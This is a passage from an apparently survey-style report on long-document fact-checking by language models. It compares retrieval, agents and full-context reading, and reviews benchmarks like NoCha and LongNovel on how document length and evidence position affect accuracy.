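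The encoder was tested on 337 answers about documents averaging 17,500 tokens, with false phrases inserted into half of the answers. It found 55% of the unsupported material, while a version limited to 8,000 tokens found 6%. On F1, which also penalises false alarms, the scores were 0.50 and 0.10. Checking a 16,000-token input took 32 milliseconds, which is fast enough to run before a user sees the answer. But the time rises faster than the length, from 11 milliseconds at 8,000 tokens to 63 at 24,000.

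Liu and colleagues say that the shorter model missed errors because the evidence lay outside its window. This is strange, because a checker that can't see the evidence should mark more of the answer as unsupported, not less. The short model may label words as supported by default when it finds nothing relevant, or truncation may have removed part of the answer, which comes last in the input. Either way, the experiment shows that truncating a document is a bad way to check against it. Liu and colleagues also argue that checking in chunks often fails, but they did not test a chunked or retrieval-based system.

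The encoder missed 45% of the unsupported material. On short documents, it did worse than an existing 8,000-token model, with an F1 of 0.53 against 0.62. In a separate test of whether it could recover a word from distant evidence, it was reliable only up to about 2,000 tokens and did poorly beyond 4,000, so its 32,000-token window doesn't guarantee that it can connect an answer to evidence 32,000 tokens away.

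### An agent that searches and rereads

In all of these designs, what the checker will read is fixed before it starts. An agent, by contrast, is a language model that can use tools and decide what to do next based on the results. Given the diesel claim, it could search for "diesel", find the 2022 figure on page 38, search again for the 2023 figure, and then look for restatements before doing the arithmetic. This suits dispersed evidence because the agent can use what it finds first to decide what to look for next, but it may stop too early.

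The evidence for agents on single long documents is thin. *Beyond Top-K* (2026) compares an agent with ordinary retrieval on 51 questions about one document. The agent beat embedding-based retrieval by 23.5 percentage points, even after tuning had raised the retrieval's accuracy from 15.7% to 35.3%. But BM25, which only matches words, got 51.0%, just 7.8 points behind the agent. On the 22 questions where only one of the two was right, the agent won 13 and BM25 won 9, which is close to an even split. These results are a good reason to doubt embeddings on that document, but they don't show that an agent is worth the extra effort. The study also used questions rather than claims, so it didn't test whether an agent would accept a false claim.

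### What happens when researchers compare them

The answer has changed as models have improved. *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models* (2025) describes this change for question answering. An early study found that a Llama 2 model with a 4,000-token window and simple retrieval did as well as a version that read the full document in a 16,000-token window. With GPT-4, reading the full document worked better. Retrieval then did better when researchers kept the retrieved passages in their original order.

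Zhao and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B judged claims about company filings more accurately when given the whole filing than when given retrieved passages. GPT-4o with retrieval got 76.2% of the claims right, compared with 93.3% for human experts.

The system that won the FEVER 8 competition in 2025 used search but still gave its model a lot of text to read. Competitors had to check 1,000 real-world claims against a collection of web text, using open models on a single graphics card and at most 60 seconds per claim on average. Ullrich and Drchal (2025), in *AIC CTU@FEVER 8*, split the collection into chunks of about 2,000 characters and retrieved the 40 most similar to the claim. To limit repetition, they then picked ten of these, giving similarity to the claim three times as much weight as difference from the chunks already chosen. They added the chunks before and after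 each one, for a total of up to 60,000 characters, or about 33 pages. Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, then used this text to produce questions, answers and a verdict in a single call.

The system gave both the right verdict and sound evidence for 33% of claims, against 27% for the runner-up and 20% for the organisers' baseline. Ullrich and Drchal mainly credit the amount of text they gave the model, since the baseline worked with single sentences. That is plausible, but they didn't test it by shortening the text and keeping everything else the same, and they also note that their model was very recent. The ranking also depends on the scoring method. On the competition's older measure, their system scored 0.41 and the baseline scored 0.50.

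In the newest and most direct comparison, Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues gave five models the same prompt with either a whole scientific manuscript or the ten passages that a search had returned. One set of 500 claims came from the manuscripts, so all were true. Another set had 175 claims by peer reviewers, such as that a paper lacks a certain experiment. These had four possible verdicts, including "partially supported", and the researchers kept only claims for which the authors' replies and the manuscript led to the same label. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts, with passages found by embedding search and a reranker. For the manuscript claims, it also includes a test in which the model got only the paragraph that the claim came from.

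| Model | True claims: whole manuscript | True claims: ten passages | True claims: source paragraph | Reviewers' claims: whole manuscript | Reviewers' claims: ten passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 86.6 | 90.4 | 98.8 | 53.6 | 49.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79.2 | 85.2 | 95.8 | 51.3 | 49.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76.4 | 84.4 | 86.0 | 44.5 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.8 | 81.4 | 87.2 | 30.2 | 42.3 |
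| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.3 | 86.0 | 81.6 | 21.3 | 29.1 |

On the true claims, every model did better with ten passages than with the whole manuscript. But a checker that always answered "supported" would score 100% on these claims, so we can't tell whether retrieval makes a checker more accurate or only more willing to agree. It may be the latter, because the search had a recall of only 53% in its top ten, judged by the section each claim came from, yet o4-mini accepted 90.4% of the claims. o4-mini may have accepted claims without proper evidence, or the same facts may have appeared in other passages, since papers repeat facts.

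The reviewers' claims are the better test because they include false ones. On these, the three weaker models did better with retrieval. The two stronger models did slightly better with the whole manuscript, but only by about four to seven claims, which is best treated as a draw. Retrieval may have helped less here because reviewers often complain that something is missing. No model did well in either setting, and all five are well behind the best models of late 2026, which may handle a whole manuscript better.

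Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues also read 150 of the retrieval systems' errors on the true claims. In 36% of them, the search had missed the passage, a problem that better search would fix. In 55%, better search would not help because the model had the right passage but was too strict, for example by not confirming an exact figure.

Having a language model choose the passages may not help either. *DeepSciVerify* (Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that checks whether cited papers support the claims that cite them. The system reads the abstract first and turns to the full text only if the abstract doesn't settle the claim. It got 86.7% right when embedding search chose the passages and 83.3% when GPT-5.4 read the paper and chose them, a difference of about three claims out of 91.

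The two-step order is the more useful idea. The abstract settled 67% of the claims, so only the rest needed a search of the full text. Sadeghi and colleagues deliberately used a cautious model for the first step. From abstracts alone, GPT-5.4 answered "not enough evidence" for 33% of the claims that the abstract did support. That would be a serious fault in a final verdict, but here it only leads to a search of the full text. A checker for the port's report could similarly search first and read all 200 pages only if the search leaves the claim open. It would still miss the restated diesel figure, because page 38 appears to settle the claim.

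## How much accuracy is lost when only length and position change?

Small open models can lose all the benefit of reading the evidence once a few thousand tokens of irrelevant text surround it. The strongest models of late 2026 lose much less, and one still picks out the right passage almost every time from prompts of up to a million tokens. These results are hard to compare because most tests at the longest lengths measure how well a model finds information rather than how well it judges a claim.

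To isolate the effect of length, researchers such as Bernardelle and colleagues keep the claim and the gold evidence fixed and add irrelevant filler text.

### Gold evidence inside an article about llamas

The researchers used 4,000 claims from HoVer, 4,000 from FEVEROUS, whose evidence includes Wikipedia tables as well as sentences, and 907 climate claims from ClimateFEVER. For each claim, they joined the gold evidence into one block and placed it in text from Wikipedia's article on the llama. The prompts were 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 or 16,384 tokens long, and the block sat at one of eleven depths, from the beginning (0%) to the end (100%). They tested five open models in all 44 combinations of length and depth: Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion, and Qwen3 with 8 and 32 billion.

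The five models also took two baseline tests. In one, they saw only the claim and had to answer from memory. In the other, they saw the claim and the evidence with no filler. The table gives the range of accuracy across the models.

| Dataset | Claim only | Claim and evidence | Gain from evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| HoVer | 53–64% | 61–65% | 1–10 points |
| FEVEROUS | 61–64% | 76–82% | 14–20 points |
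| ClimateFEVER | 72–83% | 79–85% | 1–8 points |

FEVEROUS is the only dataset on which changing length and position could lower accuracy much, because the models did poorly on HoVer even with perfect evidence and no filler, and did nearly as well on ClimateFEVER without any evidence as with it. The published recall figures imply that about 72% of ClimateFEVER's claims share one verdict, so always giving that verdict would match what Llama 3.1 8B scored from the claims alone.

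### The edges of the prompt

Averaged over all depths, accuracy was typically lower at 8,192 and 16,384 tokens than at 2,048. The next table gives results for FEVEROUS, with the best and worst of the four lengths where there are two figures. The last column shows how much of the evidence's benefit survived in the worst case, which is

(accuracy with filler − accuracy from the claim only) / (accuracy without filler − accuracy from the claim only).

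A score of 100% means the filler did not reduce accuracy, 0% means the model was only as accurate as it would have been without the evidence, and a negative score means it was less accurate than that.

| Model | Claim only | Evidence, no filler | Evidence first | Evidence in the middle | Benefit kept in the middle, at worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 76% | 70 / 56% | 53 / 46% | −114% |
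| Qwen2.5 7B | 62% | 82% | 75 / 69% | 63 / 52% | −50% |
| Qwen3 8B | 61% | 81% | 80 / 79% | 69 / 55% | −30% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62% | 82% | 84 / 83% | 83 / 71% | 45% |
| Qwen3 32B | 64% | 82% | 84 / 80% | 83 / 76% | 67% |

Nelson Liu and colleagues popularized this pattern in 2023 as "lost in the middle", after finding that models answered questions best when the relevant text was near the beginning or end of the prompt. Here, accuracy fell even though the evidence was still near the beginning. Qwen3 8B got 80% right when a 4,096-token prompt opened with the evidence, but 57% when about 400 tokens of text about llamas, less than a page, came first. The prompt was no longer and the evidence had barely moved, so the drop looks more like confusion about what the text is for than a limit on how much text the model can handle.

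Length affects the accuracy of at least some models even when the position stays the same. With the evidence at 70% depth, Llama 3.1 70B got 83% right at 2,048 tokens and 64% at 8,192. The average accuracy of the two Qwen3 models was lowest at 4,096 tokens and partly recovered at 8,192. With the evidence in the middle, Qwen3 32B scored 76% at 4,096 tokens but 83% at 16,384, slightly above its score without filler. Bernardelle and colleagues suggest that this may be due to how the models allocate attention or the lengths they trained on. Another possibility is that the particular stretch of the llama article that fills 4,096 tokens lowers their accuracy, which a second filler text would have tested.

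Qwen3 32B was the steadiest of the five models across lengths. The 70-billion-parameter Llama was much steadier than the smaller Llama, but size isn't the whole explanation, because Qwen3 32B is less than half the size of the larger Llama.

### Worse than no evidence

On ClimateFEVER, with the evidence at 80% depth, all five models scored below their claim-only baseline, even at whichever length suited them best.

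| Model | Claim only | Best length | Worst length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72% | 67% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75% | 44% | 33% |
| Qwen3 8B | 79% | 47% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83% | 65% | 44% |
| Qwen3 32B | 82% | 77% | 70% |

A model that overlooked the evidence and answered from memory would have matched its claim-only score. These models did worse, so the filler must have changed answers they would otherwise have got right. Always giving the rarer of the two verdicts would score about 28%. The two worst results were close to that, at 33%, so these models may have given nearly every claim the same verdict. Replies with no usable verdict would also lower the score. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these explanations, but a count of each model's "supported" and "refuted" answers would.

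Bernardelle and colleagues write that Qwen3 32B, on average, stayed above the claim-only baseline at every depth and length. This is hard to reconcile with their figures. At 80% depth and 4,096 tokens, the model got 54% on HoVer, 73% on FEVEROUS and at most 77% on ClimateFEVER. That averages at most 68%, while the model averaged 70% when given only the claims. Weighting the average by the number of claims doesn't resolve the discrepancy.

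### Which way the design tilts the result

These numbers don't apply directly to a leading model checking a 200-page report. Most features of the experiment make the loss look smaller than it would be on a real document, but the choice of models makes it look larger.

| Feature of the test | Likely effect on the measured loss |
|---|---|
| Filler from one unrelated article | Too small, because nothing in it resembles the evidence, unless the change of subject itself confuses the model |
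| All the evidence in one block | Too small for claims with dispersed evidence |
| At most 16,384 tokens | Too small for longer documents |
| Claims that models partly know | Too small, because memory can replace missed evidence |
| Only two verdicts | Too small, because guesses are often right |
| Small open models | Too large for the best current models |

When there are only two verdicts, the drop in accuracy understates how often a checker fails to use the evidence, because guesses are right half the time. Suppose a checker is right 82% of the time when it uses the evidence and 50% when it guesses. If its accuracy drops to 52%, it has lost 30 points, but it is guessing on 94% of the claims.

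### Length with nothing to distract

Adding an article about llamas to a prompt both lengthens the prompt and distracts the model. The experiments by Du and colleagues, which put filler between the facts and the question, help separate the effect of length from that of distraction.

The closest task to giving a verdict is MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions. With up to 30,000 tokens of filler, Llama 3.1 8B could recite 970 of 1,000 problems exactly, but its accuracy dropped by 24.2%. When it could not attend to the filler, its accuracy still fell from 62.8% to 41.7%, so most of the loss remained without the distraction. Mistral 7B, another small open model, fell from 53.8% to 42.0% in the same test.

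Larger models lost much less. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost one point on MMLU and seven on school mathematics problems, while Gemini 2.0 lost about four on MMLU and gained six on the mathematics problems. Du and colleagues also report results for Claude, but these are best ignored. The reported loss of 67.6 points on MMLU would leave Claude at 14.6%, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and its figures for two other tasks are identical to each other.

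Their remedy is to have the model first copy out the relevant material, then answer from a fresh prompt containing only that material and the question. On mathematics problems with 26,250 tokens of filler, this raised Mistral 7B's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. On a harder question-answering test, it raised GPT-4o's accuracy by up to four points. A checker for the port's report could copy out every passage on diesel, then judge the claim from those passages alone. But it could still miss the correction on page 190 when copying, just as a search could.

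### From 32,000 to 200,000 tokens

The largest study of length, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026), put 172 billion tokens through 35 open models. Roig, who works at Kamiwaza AI, filled a database with invented facts and used templates to turn them into documents, so the models couldn't know the facts from training and a program could score the answers. Some questions asked for a fact from one document, some required combining several documents, and some asked about things the documents didn't contain. Each model answered at four temperatures (a setting for how random its output is), eight times each.

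The test covered all 35 models at 32,000 tokens, 26 at 128,000 and 11 at 200,000. The median loss in accuracy from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens was 10.4 percentage points. The 11 models tested at 200,000 lost an average of 23.9 points from their scores at 32,000. Losses varied widely between models, as these four show.

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 93.9% | 87.9% | 82.7% |
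| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.5% | 63.9% | 61.6% |
| GLM 4.7 | 86.4% | 83.2% | 57.1% |
| GLM 4.6 | 93.3% | 85.8% | 37.7% |

GLM 4.7 lost less accuracy than any other capable model up to 128,000 tokens and then dropped 26 points, so a good result at one length is weak evidence of how a model will do at the next. Temperature mattered far less, rarely changing a model's overall accuracy by more than three points.

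For fact-checking, the most important questions are those about things that aren't in the document, because inventing an answer is much like accepting a claim the document never supports. At 32,000 tokens, the median model invented an answer about 25% of the time and the best model 1.19%. Roig stresses that the best model's rate nearly tripled at 128,000 tokens, but it was still only 3.19%. Across the 26 models, the median rise was about four percentage points, and seven models improved. At 200,000 tokens, no model stayed below 10%, and GLM 4.6 went from 7% to over 70%. However, most of the models with the lowest rates at 128,000 tokens didn't support 200,000, so the 10% floor partly reflects which models were left.

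Roig's study doesn't isolate length as Bernardelle's does, because its longer prompts contained more documents of the same kind. The extra documents add near matches and give the model more to combine, so the lost accuracy isn't all due to length. Qwen3 Coder 480B lost 11 points between 32,000 and 200,000 tokens on questions about a single document, but 32 points on questions that required several. Roig's test may be the more realistic one, because annual reports also grow by adding similar material.

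### Up to a million tokens

Ebrahimzadeh and Salili tested length and position more extensively, using four of the cheaper commercial models. In this part of their study, they inserted a paragraph of invented facts into versions of Balzac's novels, varying its depth and the length of the text. They used ten depths and ten lengths, up to the most each model could accept. They asked each model 30 questions per text, with and without an instruction to admit when an answer was missing, for 200 quizzes per model. GPT-5 mini graded the answers and agreed with a human on 59 out of 60. One flaw is that they made the shorter texts by summarising the novels, so the surrounding prose changed along with its length.

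With ordinary instructions, Gemini 2.5 Flash reported 98.4% of the facts correctly on average and 99.0% at a million tokens, so it showed no loss. DeepSeek-V3.2 did about as well, but it accepts at most 128,000 tokens. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 78.7% and fell to 68.0% at 175,000 tokens. Its accuracy on reasoning questions dropped to nearly 50% when the facts were in the middle of the text and recovered when they were nearer the end. GPT-5 mini's accuracy at reporting facts dipped to about 80% when the facts were exactly halfway through.

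Laboratories now use harder retrieval tests, such as OpenAI's MRCR. According to CodingFleet, an MRCR prompt contains eight very similar items, such as eight poems on one topic, and the model has to return a specified one, such as the fourth. This is closer to picking one year's diesel figure from several than to finding a single odd sentence. GPT-5.5 scored 98.1% on prompts of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens but 83.1% on prompts of 64,000 to 128,000, so its accuracy fell long before its context window was full.

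Scores at the longest lengths have risen quickly. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) put Claude Opus 4.6 at 76%, GPT-5.4 at 36.6% and Gemini 3 Pro at 24.5% in March 2026, on prompts of up to a million tokens. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens and 96.3% between 512,000 and a million. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5% and 73.8% on the same ranges. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presented a newer leading model in November.

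The best models lose almost no accuracy on this kind of retrieval, but they still lose some on tasks that require working through more of the text. GraphWalks, one such test, fills the prompt with a list of links between points, which the model must trace. Agentpedia, citing Anthropic's system card, reports that Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 out of 100 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million when it had to follow links outward step by step. When it only had to find the points that link directly to a given one, it scored 97.5 at a million tokens.

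Independent testers also find errors at much shorter lengths. Artificial Analysis' *AA-LCR v1.1* tests how well models reason about documents of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens. The top score in November 2026 was 88.7%, by Kimi K3. But without results for the same questions on shortened versions of the documents, nobody can tell how many of the errors are due to length and how many to the difficulty of the questions.

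### Checking figures in a million tokens

Unlike these million-token tests, *VELC-Bench* (Dilmegani, 2026) has models judge whether claims are true, such as the claim that Adobe's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was $6.40 billion. The true claims use the figure from a company transcript. A program makes the false ones by raising or lowering the figure by 8% to 25%, while keeping its unit and precision. The transcript is placed 10%, 50% or 90% of the way through the model's input.

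In *RELC-Bench*, Dilmegani describes a companion test in which models must supply a figure instead of checking one they are given. The table compares the two tests for some of the models.

| Model | Tokens in the claim test | Claims: beginning | Claims: middle | Claims: end | Claims: average | Finding a figure: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 850,000 | 91.2% | 97.0% | 87.9% | 92.0% | 97% |
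| GPT-5.5 | 1,000,000 | 85.3% | 96.9% | 82.2% | 88.1% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,000,000 | 85.3% | 78.3% | 76.3% | 80.0% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 250,000 | 82.4% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 78.0% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1,000,000 | 76.5% | 75.4% | 64.0% | 72.0% | 91% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 1,000,000 | 85.3% | 21.3% | 69.7% | 58.8% | 56.4% |

Only Qwen 3.6 Plus and, by a slim margin, GPT-5.4 mini did worst in the middle, and the two leading models did best there. But most of the differences between positions are too small to trust. The test has 100 claims, or about 33 per position, so Claude Fable 5's nine-point gap between middle and end is about three claims. Some of the percentages, including Gemini 3.1 Pro's 78.3%, can't come from 33 or 34 claims, so the stated number of claims can't be right for every model.

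The benchmark also has no version with only the relevant transcript, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy the extra text costs. The models read different amounts of text, and Claude Fable 5 searched its text as a file instead of reading all of it, so its score is for a model combined with a search tool. The scoring program searches each reply for the words "yes" and "no", and Dilmegani's description is inconsistent about which word it checks for first. Dilmegani also argues that rejecting a false figure is easier because the model only has to spot a mismatch, but the model can't do that without first finding the true figure.

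The last two columns show that Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the right figure 91% of the time when asked for it, but judged only 72% of the claims correctly, where guessing would get about half. To judge a claim, the model only has to find the figure and compare it with the one claimed. The gap may come from other differences between the two tests, such as how hard their figures are to find. If not, a checker would do better to ask the model for the figure and let a program make the comparison, which is close to what Du and colleagues recommend.

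In a third test, Dilmegani (*HALC-Bench*) asked models for figures that the target document doesn't contain. GPT-5.5 avoided inventing a figure 98.1% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6%, compared with 87.2% for GLM-5.1 and 81.4% for Claude Opus 4.8. Although Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely invented a figure, it got a fifth of the claims wrong when the document did contain the figure.

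## How well do models judge claims about novels and other very long texts?

In 2024, Karpinska and colleagues tested models on pairs of claims about novels. The best model judged both claims correctly in 56% of the pairs, while people who had read the books rarely made a mistake. Models have improved since then. On a newer test with texts of 16,000 to 100,000 tokens, the choice of model matters more than the length of the text. There are fewer tests on regulations and scientific papers, and most of them measure something slightly different from how well a model judges a claim against one long document.

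### Claims by people who had read the book

Karpinska and colleagues called their benchmark NoCha, short for "a novel challenge". They asked 23 people which recent novels they had already read, so nobody had to read a whole book for the study. For each pair of claims, a reader wrote a true claim and then a false one about the same event or character. The 1,001 pairs cost $3,330 in total.

One pair of claims is about the fantasy novel *The Tainted Cup*. The true claim is that an expert named Nusis can't work out what type of portal a key opens, and the false claim is that she can. The "key" is really a cure for a poison and doesn't open any portal. A checker that searched the book for "key" and "portal" could easily miss this.

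Using recent novels keeps models from answering from memory, although four of the 67 books were classics. Pairing the claims makes guessing harder, because both claims in a pair name the same characters and sound about equally likely.

Other readers of the same books agreed with 148 of 152 labels (97.4%). This figure is for single claims, so it is fairer to compare it with GPT-4o's 76.7% accuracy on single claims than with its 55.8% on pairs.

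| Model | Pairs | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.8% | 77.5% | 75.9% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 49.4% | 82.2% | 64.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 48.1% | 59.7% | 83.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.0% | 55.3% | 83.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.2% | 57.2% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 34.2% | 51.7% | 78.1% |
| Command R (best open model) | 22.5% | 74.4% | 44.3% |

The models did not all judge the same pairs, because some books were too long for some models and the Gemini models refused about half of the requests.

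GPT-4o failed 273 of its 617 pairs. The published counts imply that it got both claims wrong in only 15 of these. In the other 258, it gave two contradictory claims the same verdict, accepting both about as often as it rejected both. A model with a firm but mistaken idea of the plot would have got both claims wrong, which GPT-4o rarely did.

Models were less accurate when claims depended on more of the text. Annotators sorted 121 of the pairs by how much text was needed to check them. Across the six commercial models, pair accuracy was 59.8% for pairs that needed only one or two sentences, 47.6% for those that needed a longer passage and 41.6% for those that needed the whole book. Almost half of these pairs needed the whole book. Only 15 needed just a sentence or two, so the 59.8% is a rough figure. Even so, it is far below what models achieve on needle tests. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, scored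 100% on a simple one at 128,000 tokens.

Karpinska and colleagues also gave GPT-4o only the excerpts that best matched the words of the claim. With five excerpts, it rejected 90% of the false claims but also 66% of the true ones, so it seems to have treated missing evidence as a sign that the claim was false. With 50 excerpts, about 17% of a typical book, it got 51.0% of pairs right, compared with 58.2% of the same pairs when given the whole book. Using excerpts worked best on the 15 pairs that a sentence or two could settle, with a score of 73.3%.

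Four of the books are short-story collections, which allowed a small test of how text length affects accuracy. The models judged the same claims when given either the whole collection, about 129,000 tokens, or only the relevant story. Claude 3 Opus's pair accuracy was up to 44.5 points lower with the whole collection. Accuracy fell less for the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and only a little for the Gemini models.

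Pair accuracy also varied with the novel's setting, from 56.4% for historical fiction to 46.8% for contemporary fiction and 38.8% for fantasy and other speculative fiction. Length can't fully explain this, because the historical novels were longer on average than the contemporary ones. A more likely reason is that a model's knowledge of the real world is less useful in an invented world.

Some correct verdicts came with faulty explanations. Three of the researchers read the models' explanations for books they knew and found errors in 17% of Claude 3 Opus's explanations for correct verdicts, 22% of GPT-4o's and 66% of Gemini 1.5 Flash's. For example, GPT-4o correctly rejected a claim about who helped a character dispose of a body, but the quotation it gave as evidence included a sentence that isn't in the book.

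According to the website of the NoCha benchmark, *A Novel Challenge for long-context language models*, the team added 164 pairs of claims about 13 more books in November 2024. Pham, Chang and Iyyer (2025) report in *CLIPPER*, a study of synthetic training data, that OpenAI's o1-preview led the leaderboard with 67.4%. That model is now several generations old. The Decoder reported that in a different test of long fiction, by the website Fiction.Live, a June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed above 90% at 192,000 tokens, while OpenAI's o3 dropped sharply. That test doesn't score pairs of claims, so its results can't be compared with NoCha's, but they suggest that the 2024 results are a poor guide to current models.

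### Summaries with planted errors

*LongNovel*, from August 2026, tests whether models can tell faithful summaries from flawed ones. Its texts come from 29 Chinese novels and from English books such as *Tess of the d'Urbervilles*. People summarised short sections of each book. The researchers joined neighbouring sections into texts of about 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 or 100,000 tokens, and had Gemini 3 Pro compress the matching summaries to 900–1,500 words.

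They got flawed summaries in two ways. Some came from models that had summarised the text themselves and made mistakes, which other models then identified. For the rest, models rewrote the human summaries to plant errors of eight types:

- entity: the wrong person, place or organisation, such as Robert Ferrars for Edward Ferrars in *Sense and Sensibility*
- number: "more than 26,000" examination candidates, where the book has more than 20,600
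- relation: a wrong family or professional tie
- logical inversion: the opposite of what happened, such as a wife persuading her husband to be generous when she talked him out of it
- event: a wrong action or outcome
- time: events in the wrong order
- cause: a wrong reason for something
- fabrication: an action or thought that isn't in the book

The test set has 600 summaries, half of them flawed. It includes 200 summaries at each of the two shorter lengths and 100 at each of the two longer ones. A model rates each summary from 0 to 5, and a rating of 3 or more counts as "faithful".

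Two annotators checked 204 of the summaries, and their agreement was 0.902, where 1 is perfect. Agreement was lowest, at 0.820, for errors in the order of events. However, the annotators could compare each flawed summary with a faithful one, while the models see one summary at a time. The agreement shows that the labels are sound, but it doesn't measure how well a person would do at the models' task.

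### Which declines are real?

The table gives balanced accuracy, where guessing scores 0.5. The last column shows the change from the shortest to the longest texts. Its 95% margins are calculated from each model's accuracy on faithful and flawed summaries, assuming the items are independent.

| Model | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 0.785 | 0.810 | 0.830 | 0.830 | +0.045 ± 0.093 |
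| GPT-5.2-chat | 0.785 | 0.770 | 0.810 | 0.740 | −0.045 ± 0.103 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.755 | 0.665 | 0.680 | 0.670 | −0.085 ± 0.110 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 0.755 | 0.735 | 0.680 | 0.670 | −0.085 ± 0.088 |
| DeepSeek-r1 | 0.775 | 0.735 | 0.640 | 0.680 | −0.095 ± 0.087 |

*LongNovel* reports a downward trend across commercial and open models, but the test is too small to confirm this for most of the commercial ones. With only 100 summaries at 100,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of 0.670 has an uncertainty interval of 0.580 to 0.760. Its decline and GPT-5.2-chat's could be due to chance, as could DeepSeek-v4-flash's improvement. Only DeepSeek-r1's decline exceeds its margin of error, and only slightly. Many of the texts also come from the same few books, so the true margins are probably wider.

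There is stronger evidence that the two older DeepSeek models caught fewer flawed summaries at longer lengths. Between 16,000 and 100,000 tokens, DeepSeek-v3's rate fell from 58% to 36% and DeepSeek-r1's from 59% to 38%. Both drops exceed their margins of error of about 17 points. Both models accepted 98% of the faithful summaries at the longest length, so nearly all their mistakes there came from accepting flawed summaries.

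This might not be due to length alone, because the longer texts also came with longer summaries, which contain more statements to check.

The differences between models are easier to establish. At 100,000 tokens, DeepSeek-v4-flash scored 0.830 (interval 0.750 to 0.900), while its predecessor DeepSeek-v3 scored 0.670 (0.600 to 0.740). Small open models did poorly even at 16,000 tokens. At that length, Qwen3-14B accepted 98% of the faithful summaries but caught only 20% of the flawed ones. Llama 3.1 8B scored zero at the two longest lengths, worse than guessing. It failed because it repeated itself or wrote a new summary instead of rating the one it was given, and every such reply counted as wrong.

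### Prompts, search, voting and training

The order of the novel and summary in the prompt made a surprisingly large difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.680 at 64,000 tokens when the summary came after the novel and 0.400 when it came before. GPT-5.2-chat's score dropped by only 0.03 when the summary came first. The scores in the table are for the better order, with the summary last.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped some models and hurt others. At 100,000 tokens, it raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 0.670 to 0.750 but lowered DeepSeek-v3's from 0.670 to 0.610. With 100 items, either change could be due to chance, although DeepSeek-v3 scored lower with step-by-step reasoning at all four lengths.

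The retrieval system split each summary into pieces of about 75 characters and checked each piece against the most similar part of the novel. If a piece failed, the model checked it again against the full text. DeepSeek-v3 fell to chance under this system because it rejected 92% of the faithful summaries at 100,000 tokens. It had accepted 98% of them when it judged each summary whole. GPT-5.2-chat still scored 0.750.

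This was a weak test of retrieval, though, because the model still received a lot of text. The average call in the 100,000-token test used about 59,000 tokens. The results are better evidence for the effect of splitting up the summary than for the effect of reading less of the novel.

Combining three models' verdicts by majority vote didn't help much either. The best combination scored 0.820 at 100,000 tokens, while DeepSeek-v4-flash scored 0.830 on its own.

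Fine-tuning brought the largest gains. The researchers trained open models on 5,354 summaries of texts about 16,000 or 32,000 tokens long. This raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.568 to 0.773 at 16,000 tokens, and from 0.480 to 0.760 at 100,000 tokens, a length it had not trained on for this task. The small model then scored about as well as GPT-5.2-chat, but it still missed 46% of the flawed summaries at that length.

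Most of the gain came from the planted errors. When trained without them, Qwen3-8B scored only 0.577 at 16,000 tokens. The model may have learned to recognise the style of the models that planted the errors, as well as the errors themselves. Researchers could check this by testing it on the summaries without the novels. If it still scored well above 0.5, it would be relying partly on style, or on its memory of famous books.

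### Errors that models miss

Models differ more in how many errors they catch than in which types they find hard. As a group, they found wrong events and wrong numbers the easiest to catch and errors of time and cause the hardest. GPT-5.2-chat caught 83% of the wrong numbers but only 36% of the errors of time. An error counted as caught only if the model's explanation identified it, so rejecting a summary for another reason didn't count.

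Even strong models miss some wrong numbers. In one novel, an emperor leads 40,000 soldiers against a rebellion after sending 70,000 elsewhere. A summary had him putting down the rebellion with 70,000. DeepSeek-v4-flash gave the summary a perfect rating, although the text was only about 16,000 tokens long.

Models also reject good summaries. Claude Sonnet 4.5 objected to harmless rewording, and the small model GLM-4-9B marked a sentence about Tess hitting Alec with her glove as an error, then proposed the identical sentence as the correction. Qwen3-8B sometimes described an error but still gave the summary a passing score.

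These planted errors partly connect the research on edited claims with the research on long documents, because they are deliberate changes checked against texts of realistic length. Of the 300 flawed summaries, 156 have planted errors, but only 20 of those are at 100,000 tokens. A summary can have up to three types of error, and the published results by type combine all the lengths, so they can't show whether a wrong number is harder to catch in a long text than in a short one.

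The flawed summaries also differ from the faithful ones in more than the planted errors. In a published example about an examination hall, almost every phrase is different. The human-written pairs in NoCha come closer to isolating the error, but each pair was tested at only one length, except in the story collections.

### Regulations

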